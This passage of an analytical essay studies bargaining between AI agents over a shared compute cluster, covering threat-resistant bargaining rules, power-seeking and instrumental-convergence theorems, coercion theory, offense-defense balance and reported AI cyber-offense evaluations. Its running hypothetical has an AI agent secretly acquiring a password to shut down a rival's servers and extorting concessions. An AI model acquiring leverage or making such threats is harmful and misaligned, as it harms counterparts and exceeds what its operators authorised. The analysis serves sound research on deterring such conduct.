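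50 + λ(L − c)/2

which is 50 + 15λ with the earlier numbers. The password costs 5, so building pays only if 15λ is greater than 5, meaning that λ must be above 1/3. If λ were 0.2, agent 1 would negotiate a share of 53 and keep 48, less than the 50 it could have had without the password. Agent 2 would face the same sum, and neither would build.

This formula is a simplification made here for the cluster case, and the threshold of 1/3 is not a finding from the literature. The b in Garfinkel and colleagues is similar, but it measures the weight of relative arms on a different scale. A real rule might respond strongly to small threats and weakly to large ones, which one number cannot capture.

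People seem to fall somewhere in the middle. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), subjects bargained over a sum of money with changing opponents, and the experimenters drew each subject's disagreement payoff at random. Subjects responded only about half as much as theory predicts, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. If the same held in the cluster case, λ would be about 0.5. Agent 1 would negotiate 57.5 and keep 52.5, so it would still gain by getting the password. But the subjects got their disagreement payoffs by luck, and people might respond differently to someone who had deliberately acquired a way to hurt them.

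A low λ is also a weak defence against large or reusable threats. If the shutdown would cost agent 2's company 200 instead of 40, the password would be worth getting at any λ above about 0.05. If agent 1 could use the same password in ten weekly negotiations, even the original 40 would be enough at any λ above 1/30. A low λ would also discourage agents from arranging useful alternatives, because it reduces the effect of any change to the disagreement point, not just changes made by threats. A standby contract that raises agent 1's fallback by 20 adds 10 to its share when λ is 1 but only 2 when λ is 0.2.

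### Fallbacks that leave threats out

The parties could also agree on a disagreement point that contains no threats, rather than give the disagreement point less weight. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, Diffractor proposes that they still split the surplus equally, but measure it from what each side would actually do if the talks failed, given what the other would do. Agent 1 would not harm itself by shutting down the servers, so the disagreement point stays at zero and the password gains it nothing. The hot-dog vendors' shares would not change, because both would go to the beach anyway.

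Diffractor would let the fallback be a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal gives each player an instruction and no player can do better by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light works like this for two drivers at a crossroads. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium, which simplifies the mathematics.

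Games usually have many equilibria, however. Chicken has one in which only the first driver swerves and another in which only the second does, so choosing one as the fallback reopens the original dispute. With more than two players, it is also unclear what a group could get by itself, because that depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights.

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on the post, is that agents have a reason to change what they want before the bargaining starts, because the fallback depends on it. Agent 1 could rewrite itself to prefer shutting down the servers after a failed negotiation, and the shutdown would then count as its real best response. An attack that was profitable in itself, such as one that also stole customer records to sell, would count without any rewriting. The rule is also very sensitive to small differences. If the cost of the shutdown fell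 from slightly above zero to slightly below, agent 1's share would jump from 50 to 70.

The AI researcher Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that game theory and bargaining theory lack a concept of boundaries like those of living systems. Applying this concept to the disagreement point would make each side's fallback what it would have if neither crossed the other's boundary. Agent 1 could refuse any schedule it disliked, and its standby contract would count in its favour. Its fallback could not include attacking the other company's servers, even if doing so were profitable or agent 1 had come to enjoy it.

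The parties would have to agree on where the boundaries are. That is easy when servers are behind a password, but harder when a supplier has spent years making a customer depend on it or when two vendors both think the beach is theirs.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later and more developed proposal is the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It is based on what each player could gain by moving first, rather than on a fallback in which the players try to hurt each other.

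Suppose this week agent 2 sets the schedule alone, and agent 1 can only offer it money. Schedule X is worth 30 to agent 1 and 60 to agent 2. Schedule Y is worth 60 to agent 1 and 40 to agent 2. Y has the higher total, but without a payment agent 2 would choose X.

Diffractor calls the underlying procedure an initiative game. The agent with the initiative moves first and assumes that the other will do whatever is best for itself. It pays the other just enough to choose the action with the highest total payoff. If agent 1 has the initiative, it pays agent 2 20 to choose Y, which leaves agent 2 with the 60 it could have had anyway and agent 1 with 40. The surplus agent 1 can extract is therefore the highest total, 100, minus the most agent 2 could get by itself, 60.

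If agent 2 has the initiative, it can secure 60 by choosing X. Agent 1 then offers agent 2 the same 60 for choosing Y and keeps the remaining 40. The ROSE value is each agent's average over the two orders, so here agent 1 gets 40 and agent 2 gets 60.

Agent 1 now gains the ability to shut down the other company's servers, doing 40 units of harm and losing nothing itself. If it does this whatever schedule agent 2 picks, the highest total falls from 100 to 60, and the most agent 2 could get falls from 60 to 20. The difference is still 40, so agent 1 can extract as much as before. Diffractor proved that this holds in general, for any number of players. Players can have buttons that destroy any finite amount of one another's payoffs at no loss to themselves, and nobody's ROSE value changes as long as the buttons do the same damage whatever anyone else does.

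Agent 1 can get around this by making the harm conditional. Suppose it installs a program that shuts down the servers only if agent 2 picks schedule X. Agent 2 would then get 20 from X and 40 from Y, so it would pick Y without being paid. Agent 1 gets 60 when it has the initiative and still gets 40 when it doesn't, for an average of 50. The table shows how much the ability to shut down the servers adds to agent 1's share in this example, with the CoCo value from the previous section for comparison.

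| | Harm of 40 | Harm of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 20 | 100 |
| ROSE value, shutdown whatever agent 2 does | 0 | 0 |
| ROSE value, shutdown only if agent 2 picks X | 10 | 10 |

Conditional threats therefore still benefit the threatener under ROSE, but only in proportion to what it gains from the target's change of plan. Threatening more harm adds nothing once the threat is bad enough to change agent 2's mind, which here takes 20 units of harm. An agent would still have some reason to acquire the password, but no reason to look for more harmful ways to use it.

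When one side can only pay, as in this example before agent 1 got its password, ROSE is the only rule that meets five plausible conditions. Two of these are that nobody gets less than they could guarantee for themselves and that gaining a way to harm the other side doesn't change the outcome. Diffractor has no equally convincing proof for games in which both sides can act. If the players can't pay each other, a negotiation may have several ROSE solutions, and they would have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor suggested applying the rule again to that choice, so that the stakes shrink with every round, but had not proved that this works. In a later comment, Diffractor reported a new candidate that provably handles conditional threats but still needed a lot of work.

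It is not obvious that a good rule should ignore every conditional threat. One commenter pointed out that a homeowner ready to defend a store of gold also makes a conditional threat, because it makes stealing the gold a worse option for a burglar. A rule that ignored such threats would remove the value of deterrence as well as extortion.

Another commenter described a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only hand it over or throw it away. Throwing it away earns nothing, so under ROSE the customer owes about one cent. The baker could agree on a price before buying the flour, but otherwise the rule treats an ordinary refusal to sell much like a threat.

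### Who would accept such a rule

Before either agent has a password, both would benefit from a rule that ignores passwords, because neither would waste 5 units getting one. But suppose agent 1 already has the password and agent 2 cannot get one. Agent 1 can expect 65 if they split the surplus and 50 if they ignore the password, so it has no reason to agree to ignore it. It would refuse even before spending anything if it expected to be the only one able to get a password. Anbarci and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations, where very unequal parties sometimes had no rule that both preferred. An AI system that is much better at hacking than its counterparts would be in agent 1's position.

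Equal parties may not keep to the rule either. In the model by Garfinkel and colleagues, two unarmed sides get 50 each from a contested income of 100. But either could secretly buy a single gun, start a fight and be sure to win. If fighting destroys 40 units, the attacker ends up with nearly 60, so the peace doesn't hold. Both sides will keep to a rule that gives no weight to arms only if a fight would destroy at least half of what they are contesting. If a fight would destroy only a tenth, they can keep the peace only under a rule that gives arms a weight (b) of at least 0.4, and each then has to spend 10 on arms.

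The target could also discourage threats without the threatener agreeing to a new rule. Diffractor draws on a suggestion by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for dealing with someone who has a different idea of what is fair, which is to accept an unfair offer just rarely enough that the other side doesn't gain by making it. Suppose agent 1 demands 65 and would carry out the shutdown if agent 2 refused, losing 10 itself. If agent 2 accepts slightly less than 80 percent of the time, agent 1 can expect slightly less than the 50 it would have got by asking for an even split, and it has also spent 5 on the password.

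This policy also works better than a flat refusal when the agents honestly disagree. If agent 1 sincerely believes it is owed 55, agent 2 has to reject the demand only about one time in thirteen to keep agent 1 from gaining by demanding more.

The policy deters agent 1 from buying the password only if agent 1 knows about the policy and believes agent 2 will follow it. If agent 1 doesn't know or believe this, or has already bound itself to demand 65 units, it will make the demand anyway. Agent 2 would then average about 20 units by sticking to its policy, compared with 35 by giving in.

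## Whether bargaining leverage is an instrumental goal of its own

Under the split-the-surplus rule, the password would be worth 15 units a week to Agent 1 whether its company used the cluster to fold proteins, render films or do something else. This suggests that agents with very different goals might all pursue bargaining leverage, as Omohundro expected them to pursue resources and their own survival.

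### The argument from usefulness

Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents would converge on certain goals because these would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists the usual candidates. They include survival, because an agent that no longer exists can't pursue its goals, and keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent that stops wanting paperclips will make fewer of them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make it dislike power.

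Omohundro and Bostrom rarely used the word "power" for what such agents would seek. Later writers did, including Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Carlsmith argues that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, that giving these agents the right goals will be difficult, and that some of them will seek power and ultimately disempower humanity. The last step doesn't matter here, because an agent that keeps a password to get better hours has sought power over somebody even if nothing larger follows.

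### What "power" means in the theorems

The computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the idea into mathematics in 2021. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out their model in order to criticise it (Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*). A single agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. A number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it cares about later rewards. The power that a state s gives the agent is

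Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The first factor keeps the result finite when the agent is very patient. A state therefore gives an agent power if it would be a good starting point for many different goals.

Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Its rewards for the three states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the 3 is in the room, so a patient agent would choose the room. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the options from one state include a relabelled copy of the options from another, the first state gives at least as much power under most ways of reassigning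 the rewards, and moving towards it tends to be the best choice. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is the better choice under most reassignments.

Turner and colleagues' model contains no other agents. They conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but their theorems do not prove it. In this framework, the password lets agent 1 reach one more state, in which the other company's servers are down. That adds to agent 1's average reward only because some possible reward functions rate that state highly. A threatener, however, would usually rather not carry out the threat. The theorem would give the password some value, but not because agent 2 might make concessions to avoid the shutdown.

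### Power as a range of options

Tarsney uses a more general setting, in which an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events where each path ends in an outcome. Each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, and the agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its preferences at random, without favouring any outcome.

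If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If the additional lotteries extend the range in every direction, as extra money roughly does, a random agent is certain to choose that position and would even run a small risk to get it. But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what a random agent will do.

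Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first position, where it is sure to be satisfied, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't predict which position an agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

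Leverage can count as power under this definition because the definition takes other people's reactions as given. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If agent 2 would concede 65 units to anyone holding the password, taking the password adds getting 65 units to the outcomes agent 1 can bring about. But taking it may also remove an option, such as dealing with a partner who trusts agent 1, and then Tarsney's theorems no longer determine whether a random agent would take it.

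Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence best predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world of many powers, where even the strongest can't control everything and seeking power is risky. Bargaining mostly happens in a world of many powers, since an agent that could take the cluster would not need to negotiate over it. The general argument for power-seeking is therefore weakest in the situations where an agent would have the most use for leverage.

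### Useful to have, costly to pursue

An agent can benefit from having something and still have no good reason to pursue it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by hoarding resources. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that an agent with random desires leans towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. It finds no such lean towards acquiring resources or technology.

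The third tendency gives some support to leverage as an instrumental goal, since the password would give agent 1 one more option later. But Gallow also warns that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. Agent 1 would face this problem if the other company learned that it had the password.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He says money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

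Thorstad also doubts that the power-seeking theorems predict how any particular agent would behave. They describe what most agents would do if someone shuffled their rewards, whereas a real agent acts on the rewards it has. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, so at most they show that designers need to use some judgement.

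His best example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might only count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most agents would tend to enter it. But a sophisticated agent would probably see that counting sheep in a thousand different states is much the same as being switched off. Counting states would then be a poor way to predict its behaviour, and the same would apply to the states that a password leads to. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin questions an earlier step, saying that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

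Much of this criticism is aimed at the catastrophic version of the claim. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors. Leverage requires much less than that, and Agent 1 needs the other company to survive so that it can make concessions. Thorstad's bank example is a more serious objection, because an agent that cared about the other company or the law might leave the password alone even if taking it would be to its advantage. Thorstad also reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. But that proposal is obviously monstrous, so the refusal is weak evidence about whether an agent would keep a useful password that nobody had mentioned.

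### Harm with no other use

The password gives agent 1 no processor time or money, and it is valuable only because agent 2 fears losing the servers. If the other company left the cluster for good, the password would become worthless to agent 1, but a stock of processors would be as useful as before. The main reason to treat leverage as a separate instrumental goal is that it depends on a particular counterpart, and an agent might want it even if it served the agent's goals in no other way. An agent seeking leverage would also behave differently from one seeking resources.

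| Situation | Agent that wants useful resources | Agent that wants leverage |
|---|---|---|
| It finds a password to servers it has no use for | Ignores it | Keeps it |
| The counterpart has backups | Leaves them alone | Would gain by destroying them |
| It has secret access to the counterpart's machines | Prefers to keep the access secret | Needs the counterpart to know or suspect |
| The counterpart leaves for good | Keeps its resources | Has no more use for the access |

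The argument against treating leverage as a separate instrumental goal is that an agent that gathers money, computing capacity and access for ordinary reasons will end up able to threaten people anyway, and an observer can predict this without supposing that it wants leverage. The agent also doesn't need a built-in drive for leverage, because if it plans ahead, it could work out the value of a threat whenever a negotiation came up, as it would for a standby contract.

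Ordinary resource-gathering is enough to explain why capable agents would have a latent capacity to threaten, but not why an agent would spend resources breaking into servers it can't use, or delete a rival's backups before a negotiation. Explaining those actions requires assuming that the agent expects to bargain. Leverage is therefore best understood as a conditional goal, which an agent adopts when it has a suitable counterpart to bargain with and may drop when that counterpart leaves.

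### When leverage is worth seeking

Five conditions have to hold before building threat capacity for this purpose makes sense:

- The agent expects to bargain.
- The counterpart has something to lose, and the agent can reach it.
- The counterpart would believe the threat.
- The counterpart would respond by conceding.
- Nobody would punish the build-up before it paid off.

Each condition can be fairly likely without all of them being likely to hold together. Suppose agent 1 believes that the talks have an 80 percent chance of taking place, that agent 2 would give the threat a probability of one half, and that the threat sensitivity λ is 0.5. The password would then be worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 15, or 3 units a week. It costs 5, so agent 1 wouldn't buy it for a single negotiation. Over ten weeks the password would be worth 30 units, so agent 1 would buy it unless it expected to be punished.

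Whether the first condition holds depends on the agent's goal. An agent that only has to fetch milk, or whose goal is otherwise easy to satisfy, has little to bargain about. Bargaining becomes likely when an agent's goal requires things that other parties control, or when it works for a company whose interests conflict with another company's. Many of the jobs people would give AI agents are like this. Leverage is most useful to agents of moderate strength, which can't simply take what they want.

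Almost every person, company and state has something to lose, so the second condition is usually met, although good protection can put it out of reach. The third is harder to meet because a one-off threat is not believable unless the threatener has made a commitment, has a reputation for following through or would profit from carrying it out. The fourth depends on how the parties divide gains and on whether the target has committed itself to refusing. Whether these last two conditions are met depends mostly on the setting and little on the agent's goals.

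The last condition often fails when somebody is watching. Ten weeks of talks are worth about 400 units to agent 1 even without the password, because each has an 80 percent chance of taking place and would bring it 50. If there were a 10 percent chance that agent 2 would find the password before the first meeting and end the partnership, the expected loss would be 40 units, more than the 30 the password would bring. But agent 2 would also lose by walking away, so its threat to leave has the same credibility problem as agent 1's. It might prefer to change the password and carry on. The risk of losing future trade strongly deters agent 1 only if agent 2 can easily find another partner.

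Other parties may respond too. If several companies shared the cluster, each might think it was next and join the others in locking agent 1 out. A rival might also attack before agent 1's capacity was ready. When Stalin threatened Finland in 1939, he had to consider the risk that a war there would bring in the United States, Britain or France.

### Why strong coercers meet refusals

Finland was far weaker than the Soviet Union, but it refused Stalin's demands for territory and naval bases. He invaded and eventually took more land than he had first asked for, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. The political scientist Todd Sechser uses the case to explain why powerful states often fail to get their way by threats alone. His *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a coercer that demands part of something the target owns. If the target refuses, the two fight over all of it. The coercer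 doesn't know whether the target is tough, meaning that war would hurt it relatively little, or weak.

Suppose the item is worth 100 and the coercer has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 30. The war would cost a tough target 10 and a weak one 30, so a tough target would accept any demand up to 60 and a weak one any demand up to 80. If the chance that the target is tough is 40 percent, a demand for 80 would bring the coercer 56 on average. It would do better to demand 60, which either kind of target would accept.

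Now suppose the coercer builds up its forces. Its chance of winning rises to 60 percent and its own cost of war falls to 12, while war would now cost the target 12 or 36. The coercer could safely ask for 72, but asking for 96 would bring it 76.8 on average, so it asks for 96 and a tough target refuses. Before the buildup it was never refused, and now it is refused 40 percent of the time. It still gains 16.8 units on average, so the buildup is still worthwhile if it costs less than that.

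Targets become harder to coerce if they expect another demand. A weak target that accepts the first demand reveals its weakness and will face a demand for 96 next time. By refusing, it can pass for a tough target and face a demand for only 72. If the second dispute is worth half as much as the first in expectation, looking tough is worth half the difference, or 12 units. The weak target will then refuse anything above 84 in the first dispute, although it would have accepted 96 if it had expected no second one. A coercer could solve this by asking for less or by compensating the target for its lost reputation. But *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that strong coercers tend to underestimate how much reputation matters to the target.

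The target also has to believe that it will be left alone if it gives in. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that greater power makes threats more believable but promises of restraint less so. They report supporting evidence from a survey experiment in which Americans responded to a hypothetical dispute with China.

The password becomes worth buying when agent 1 can use it every week, but that is also when agent 2 has the most reason to refuse the first demand. Agent 1 might do better if it could prove that it would give up the password after one good deal, but giving it up would end the weekly income that made it worth buying.

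The evidence from real disputes is harder to interpret. Sechser writes that coercers with an advantage in nuclear capabilities tend to fail more often. A critic at Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, objected that a dataset of such threats also implausibly makes conventional military weakness look like an advantage. In Sechser's model, strong states ask for more, which could explain why their threats fail more often. A dataset of threats also misses concessions that weak states made before anyone threatened them, and these may be the largest benefit of being strong.

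### An AI that chooses its own power

Sechser's coercers begin with a given amount of power. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models an AI that starts with none and has to decide how much to acquire. The AI only wants to make paperclips, and anyone in its world can take everything from anyone weaker. It can use resources to become stronger, and it keeps doing so as long as the next increase in strength lets it seize more than the increase uses up.

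Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1. An AI can take everything held by people weaker than itself, and reaching strength s costs it 40s² units. Every increase in strength brings in more than it costs, so the AI goes to strength 1, takes all 100 units and keeps 60. If strength cost 100s² instead, the AI would stop at 0.5, take 50 units from the weaker half of the population, spend 25 and keep 25. Going to strength 1 would cost all 100 units it took. In both cases the AI doesn't value strength for its own sake, so how much it builds depends on the cost.

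Gans then gives a reason why the paperclip maker might not acquire power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals. To become powerful, the paperclip maker would need to switch on an AI whose goal was to accumulate power. That AI would become stronger than the paperclip maker and take its resources too. The paperclip maker would therefore have the same control problem with the new AI that people have with the paperclip maker, and Gans concludes that it would not switch the new AI on. It could still build AIs for research, because they would have no power to take anything from it.

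The argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goal, and Gans leaves open whether that is possible. His model also rules out coalitions, so the weaker people can't join forces to protect themselves.

The restraint would do little to prevent the kind of threat agent 1 might make. A program that shuts down servers at noon has one narrow job and does not gather resources, so agent 1 would have little reason to fear it. Gans expects that AIs without the power to seize things would have to get everything through voluntary trade, which would leave people no worse off. But power in his model means only the ability to take. An agent that could destroy a company's servers but not use them would count as powerless, yet it could still demand 65 of the 100 units.

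## Whether agents would invest in attack or in protection

So far, agent 2 has only been able to concede, refuse or leave. It could also spend money to make its company's servers harder to shut down, which would reduce what agent 1 could gain from the password.

### What protection is worth

A threat that agent 2 believes adds (L − c)/2 to agent 1's share, so agent 2 can defend its share by lowering L. Suppose the loss of 40 comes from a week without servers, and agent 2 spends 4 on a system that gets them running again in under three days. The loss falls to 16. Agent 1's threat would then be worth (16 − 10)/2, or 3, and the password costs 5, so agent 1 doesn't get it. Agent 2 negotiates a share of 50 and keeps 46 after paying for the system, compared with the 35 it would have kept without protection.

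Like the password, protection is an investment in bargaining. Agent 2 would pay up to 15 for protection, because the threat would cost it that much. Partial protection of the servers is enough if it brings L below 20, because the password then costs more than it gains in a single negotiation.

Agent 1 has to see the protection before it buys the password. If it learned of the protection only when the talks began, it would already have spent the 5 and might as well use the password to gain the 3 units it could still bring. Agent 2 would then keep 43, which is still better than 35.

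Deterrence gets harder when agent 1 can reuse the password. A threat worth 3 units a week brings in 30 over ten weekly negotiations, so agent 1 would now buy the password unless agent 2 pushed L below 11. Protection also lasts all ten weeks and would save agent 2 a total of 120 units for the same 4 units, so agent 2 would buy it even though it no longer prevented the threat.

### Whose money goes further

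The choice between attack and protection depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much it costs to inflict harm compared with what it costs to prevent it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. If less than a dollar is enough, each reaction is smaller than the increase that provoked it, and the arms race dies down. If it takes more, two states with equal budgets will probably both build forces for attack, even if neither wants to conquer anything.

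In the cluster case, the outcome depends on how much agent 1 must spend to restore L to 40. Suppose it can get round the protection for another 3, perhaps by disabling the recovery system. It would spend 8 in total and gain 15, so it goes ahead. Agent 2 ends up with 31 and would have done better to buy nothing. It could add more layers of protection, each costing it 4 and costing agent 1 another 3 to get round. But making the threat unprofitable would take four layers, which would cost 16, more than the 15 at stake, so agent 2 would rather concede. If each layer instead cost agent 1 another 6 to get round, two layers would be enough and agent 2 would keep 42.

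*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes a similar pattern when each side chooses how much to spend. As the defender spends more, the attacker's best response is at first to spend more too, then to cut back, and finally to give up when the defender's spending reaches a level called the Price of Deterrence.

Both sides can misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis notes that before 1914 most European leaders expected the attacker to win quickly and easily, which encouraged them to build large armies and rush to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. An agent that overrated its ability to break into servers might likewise invest in a threat that turned out to be worth little.

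Counting attacks is a poor way to measure the offense-defense balance for bargaining purposes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the term, including one about coercion, and points out that an aggressor could gain influence even while the risk of attack falls. In the cluster case, for example, agent 1 gets 65 in a year with no shutdowns.

### When both sides spend more

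The balance can also change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that in some kinds of conflict, this increase in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the economist Michelle Garfinkel, whose models of arming came up earlier.) Garfinkel and Dafoe compare defence to a wall along a border. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful.

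Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the people responsible for the software don't know about. If a system contains N flaws and the attacker and defender find A and D of them at random, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose there are 10 flaws. If each side finds 2, the attacker can expect to hold 1.6 zero days. If each finds 5, the number rises to 2.5. It falls back to 1.6 when each finds 8, and to zero when each finds all 10. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the defender has found so many that few remain for the attacker alone.

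Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that better tools for finding software flaws would decisively favour defence in the long run if the tools let defenders find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They call the short-run effect ambiguous because easier discovery may help attackers at first, but automated tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender.

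This is limited reassurance about threats, because agent 1 may need only one flaw. If each side found 9 of the 10 flaws, the attacker would still have a 90 percent chance of having found the one the defender missed. A real intrusion usually needs several steps, which helps the defender, but the defender may have to find nearly every flaw before L falls much. In the model, a flaw is also closed as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice repairs take time.

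Spending on attack may also undo earlier spending on defence. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models this with a ratio, R, which is the effectiveness another unit of AI adds for the attacker divided by what it adds for the defender. Once the race is under way, R gains an extra term because the attacker's AI wears down existing defences. The more the defender has built, the larger this term becomes.

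In this version of the cluster case, both agents can buy the password, the protection or both. If they decide on protection first and can see each other's decision, each buys it, neither then finds the password worth buying, and each keeps 46 units. Together they waste 8 units, compared with 10 if both had bought passwords.

If both agents must make all their choices at once, without seeing what the other does, no fixed set of choices is stable. An agent that expects no attack won't buy protection, which makes it worth attacking, which makes protection worthwhile again. In equilibrium each agent chooses at random, protecting itself five times out of six and buying the password one time in three. Each then averages 45, the same as if protection did not exist.

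If the agents can use what they buy for ten weeks, each buys both a password and protection. Each spends 9, they still divide every week's 100 units equally, and each keeps 491 instead of 500. Each would have kept 495 if neither could buy protection, but when the other has a password, each does better to buy it.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a related result for states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterring attacks takes heavy spending and any wars that occur are large. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely but quicker and less destructive.

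### Tools that serve both purposes

Passwords and recovery systems have separate uses, but many useful tools work for both attack and protection. Software that finds flaws in agent 2's servers will probably find them in agent 1's too. Suppose protection is available only as part of such a tool, which costs 6 and does everything the password and the recovery system would. An agent whose counterpart has the tool gets 35 without it and 44 with it. An agent whose counterpart has nothing gets 50 without it and 59 with it. Both therefore buy it and end up with 44 each. An agent that only wanted to be safe would buy the tool, and so would one that wanted to extort, so neither agent can learn much about the other's aims from seeing it buy.

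This is the security dilemma that Jervis described, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make others less safe. Britain depended on imports, so it needed a navy strong enough to prevent a blockade. Such a navy could also cut off anyone else's trade, and Germans knew that in any quarrel their colonies and shipping would be hostages. Similarly, an agent that secured its own supply of processors by reserving all the spare capacity at a nearby data centre would prevent its counterpart from arranging a standby contract there. Monitoring has the same problem, because an agent that watches the network it shares with another company to detect intruders will also learn how that company's machines are connected.

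Even purely defensive measures can alarm the other side if it depends on being able to strike back. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once fortifications on Germany's western border kept French troops out, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies. The fortifications were defensive, but they would stop France from coming to those countries' aid. Protection can have the same effect in the cluster case. If both agents already have passwords, each gets 50. If agent 2 then spends 4 on its recovery system, agent 1's threat is worth only 3 while agent 2's is still worth 15, so agent 2's share rises to 62.

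Jervis thought that defence and attack could still be distinguished in many cases. Russia's different railway gauge, for example, hindered invaders but didn't help Russia invade. Governments also watched for purchases that made no sense for defence, such as a railway with no commercial value near a disputed frontier. For a tool that finds flaws, the clearest sign of its owner's intentions may be what the owner does with the results. If both companies run the same software, agent 2 can report a flaw to the supplier, which protects everyone, or keep quiet about it. Keeping quiet is hard to explain as self-defence, but it is also hard for others to detect.

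### What AI systems can do in attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its most demanding test of attack skills in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, it has no planted weakness, so the models had to find their own way to administrative control of the research machines.

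OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra managed this in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in every attempt it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run cost about $50 and that AISI had spent five months building the simulation. If breaking into a real company cost this little, k would be close to zero for almost any commercial negotiation.

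Real networks would probably be harder to attack in some ways. Nobody was watching the simulated one, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make the models' public versions refuse such work. A configuration error let the models pose as machines inside the network without first breaking in from outside. This error matters less here than it would if the attacker were a stranger, because two companies that share a cluster may already have some access to each other's systems.

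Good monitoring may still give a defender a real advantage. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on individual tasks in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94 and 85 percent. But it scored 52 percent on evading detection, almost the same as the older model's 51, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

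Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also said the Zero Energy result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

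AI models' attack skills have improved faster than AISI expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models substantially exceeded both trends.

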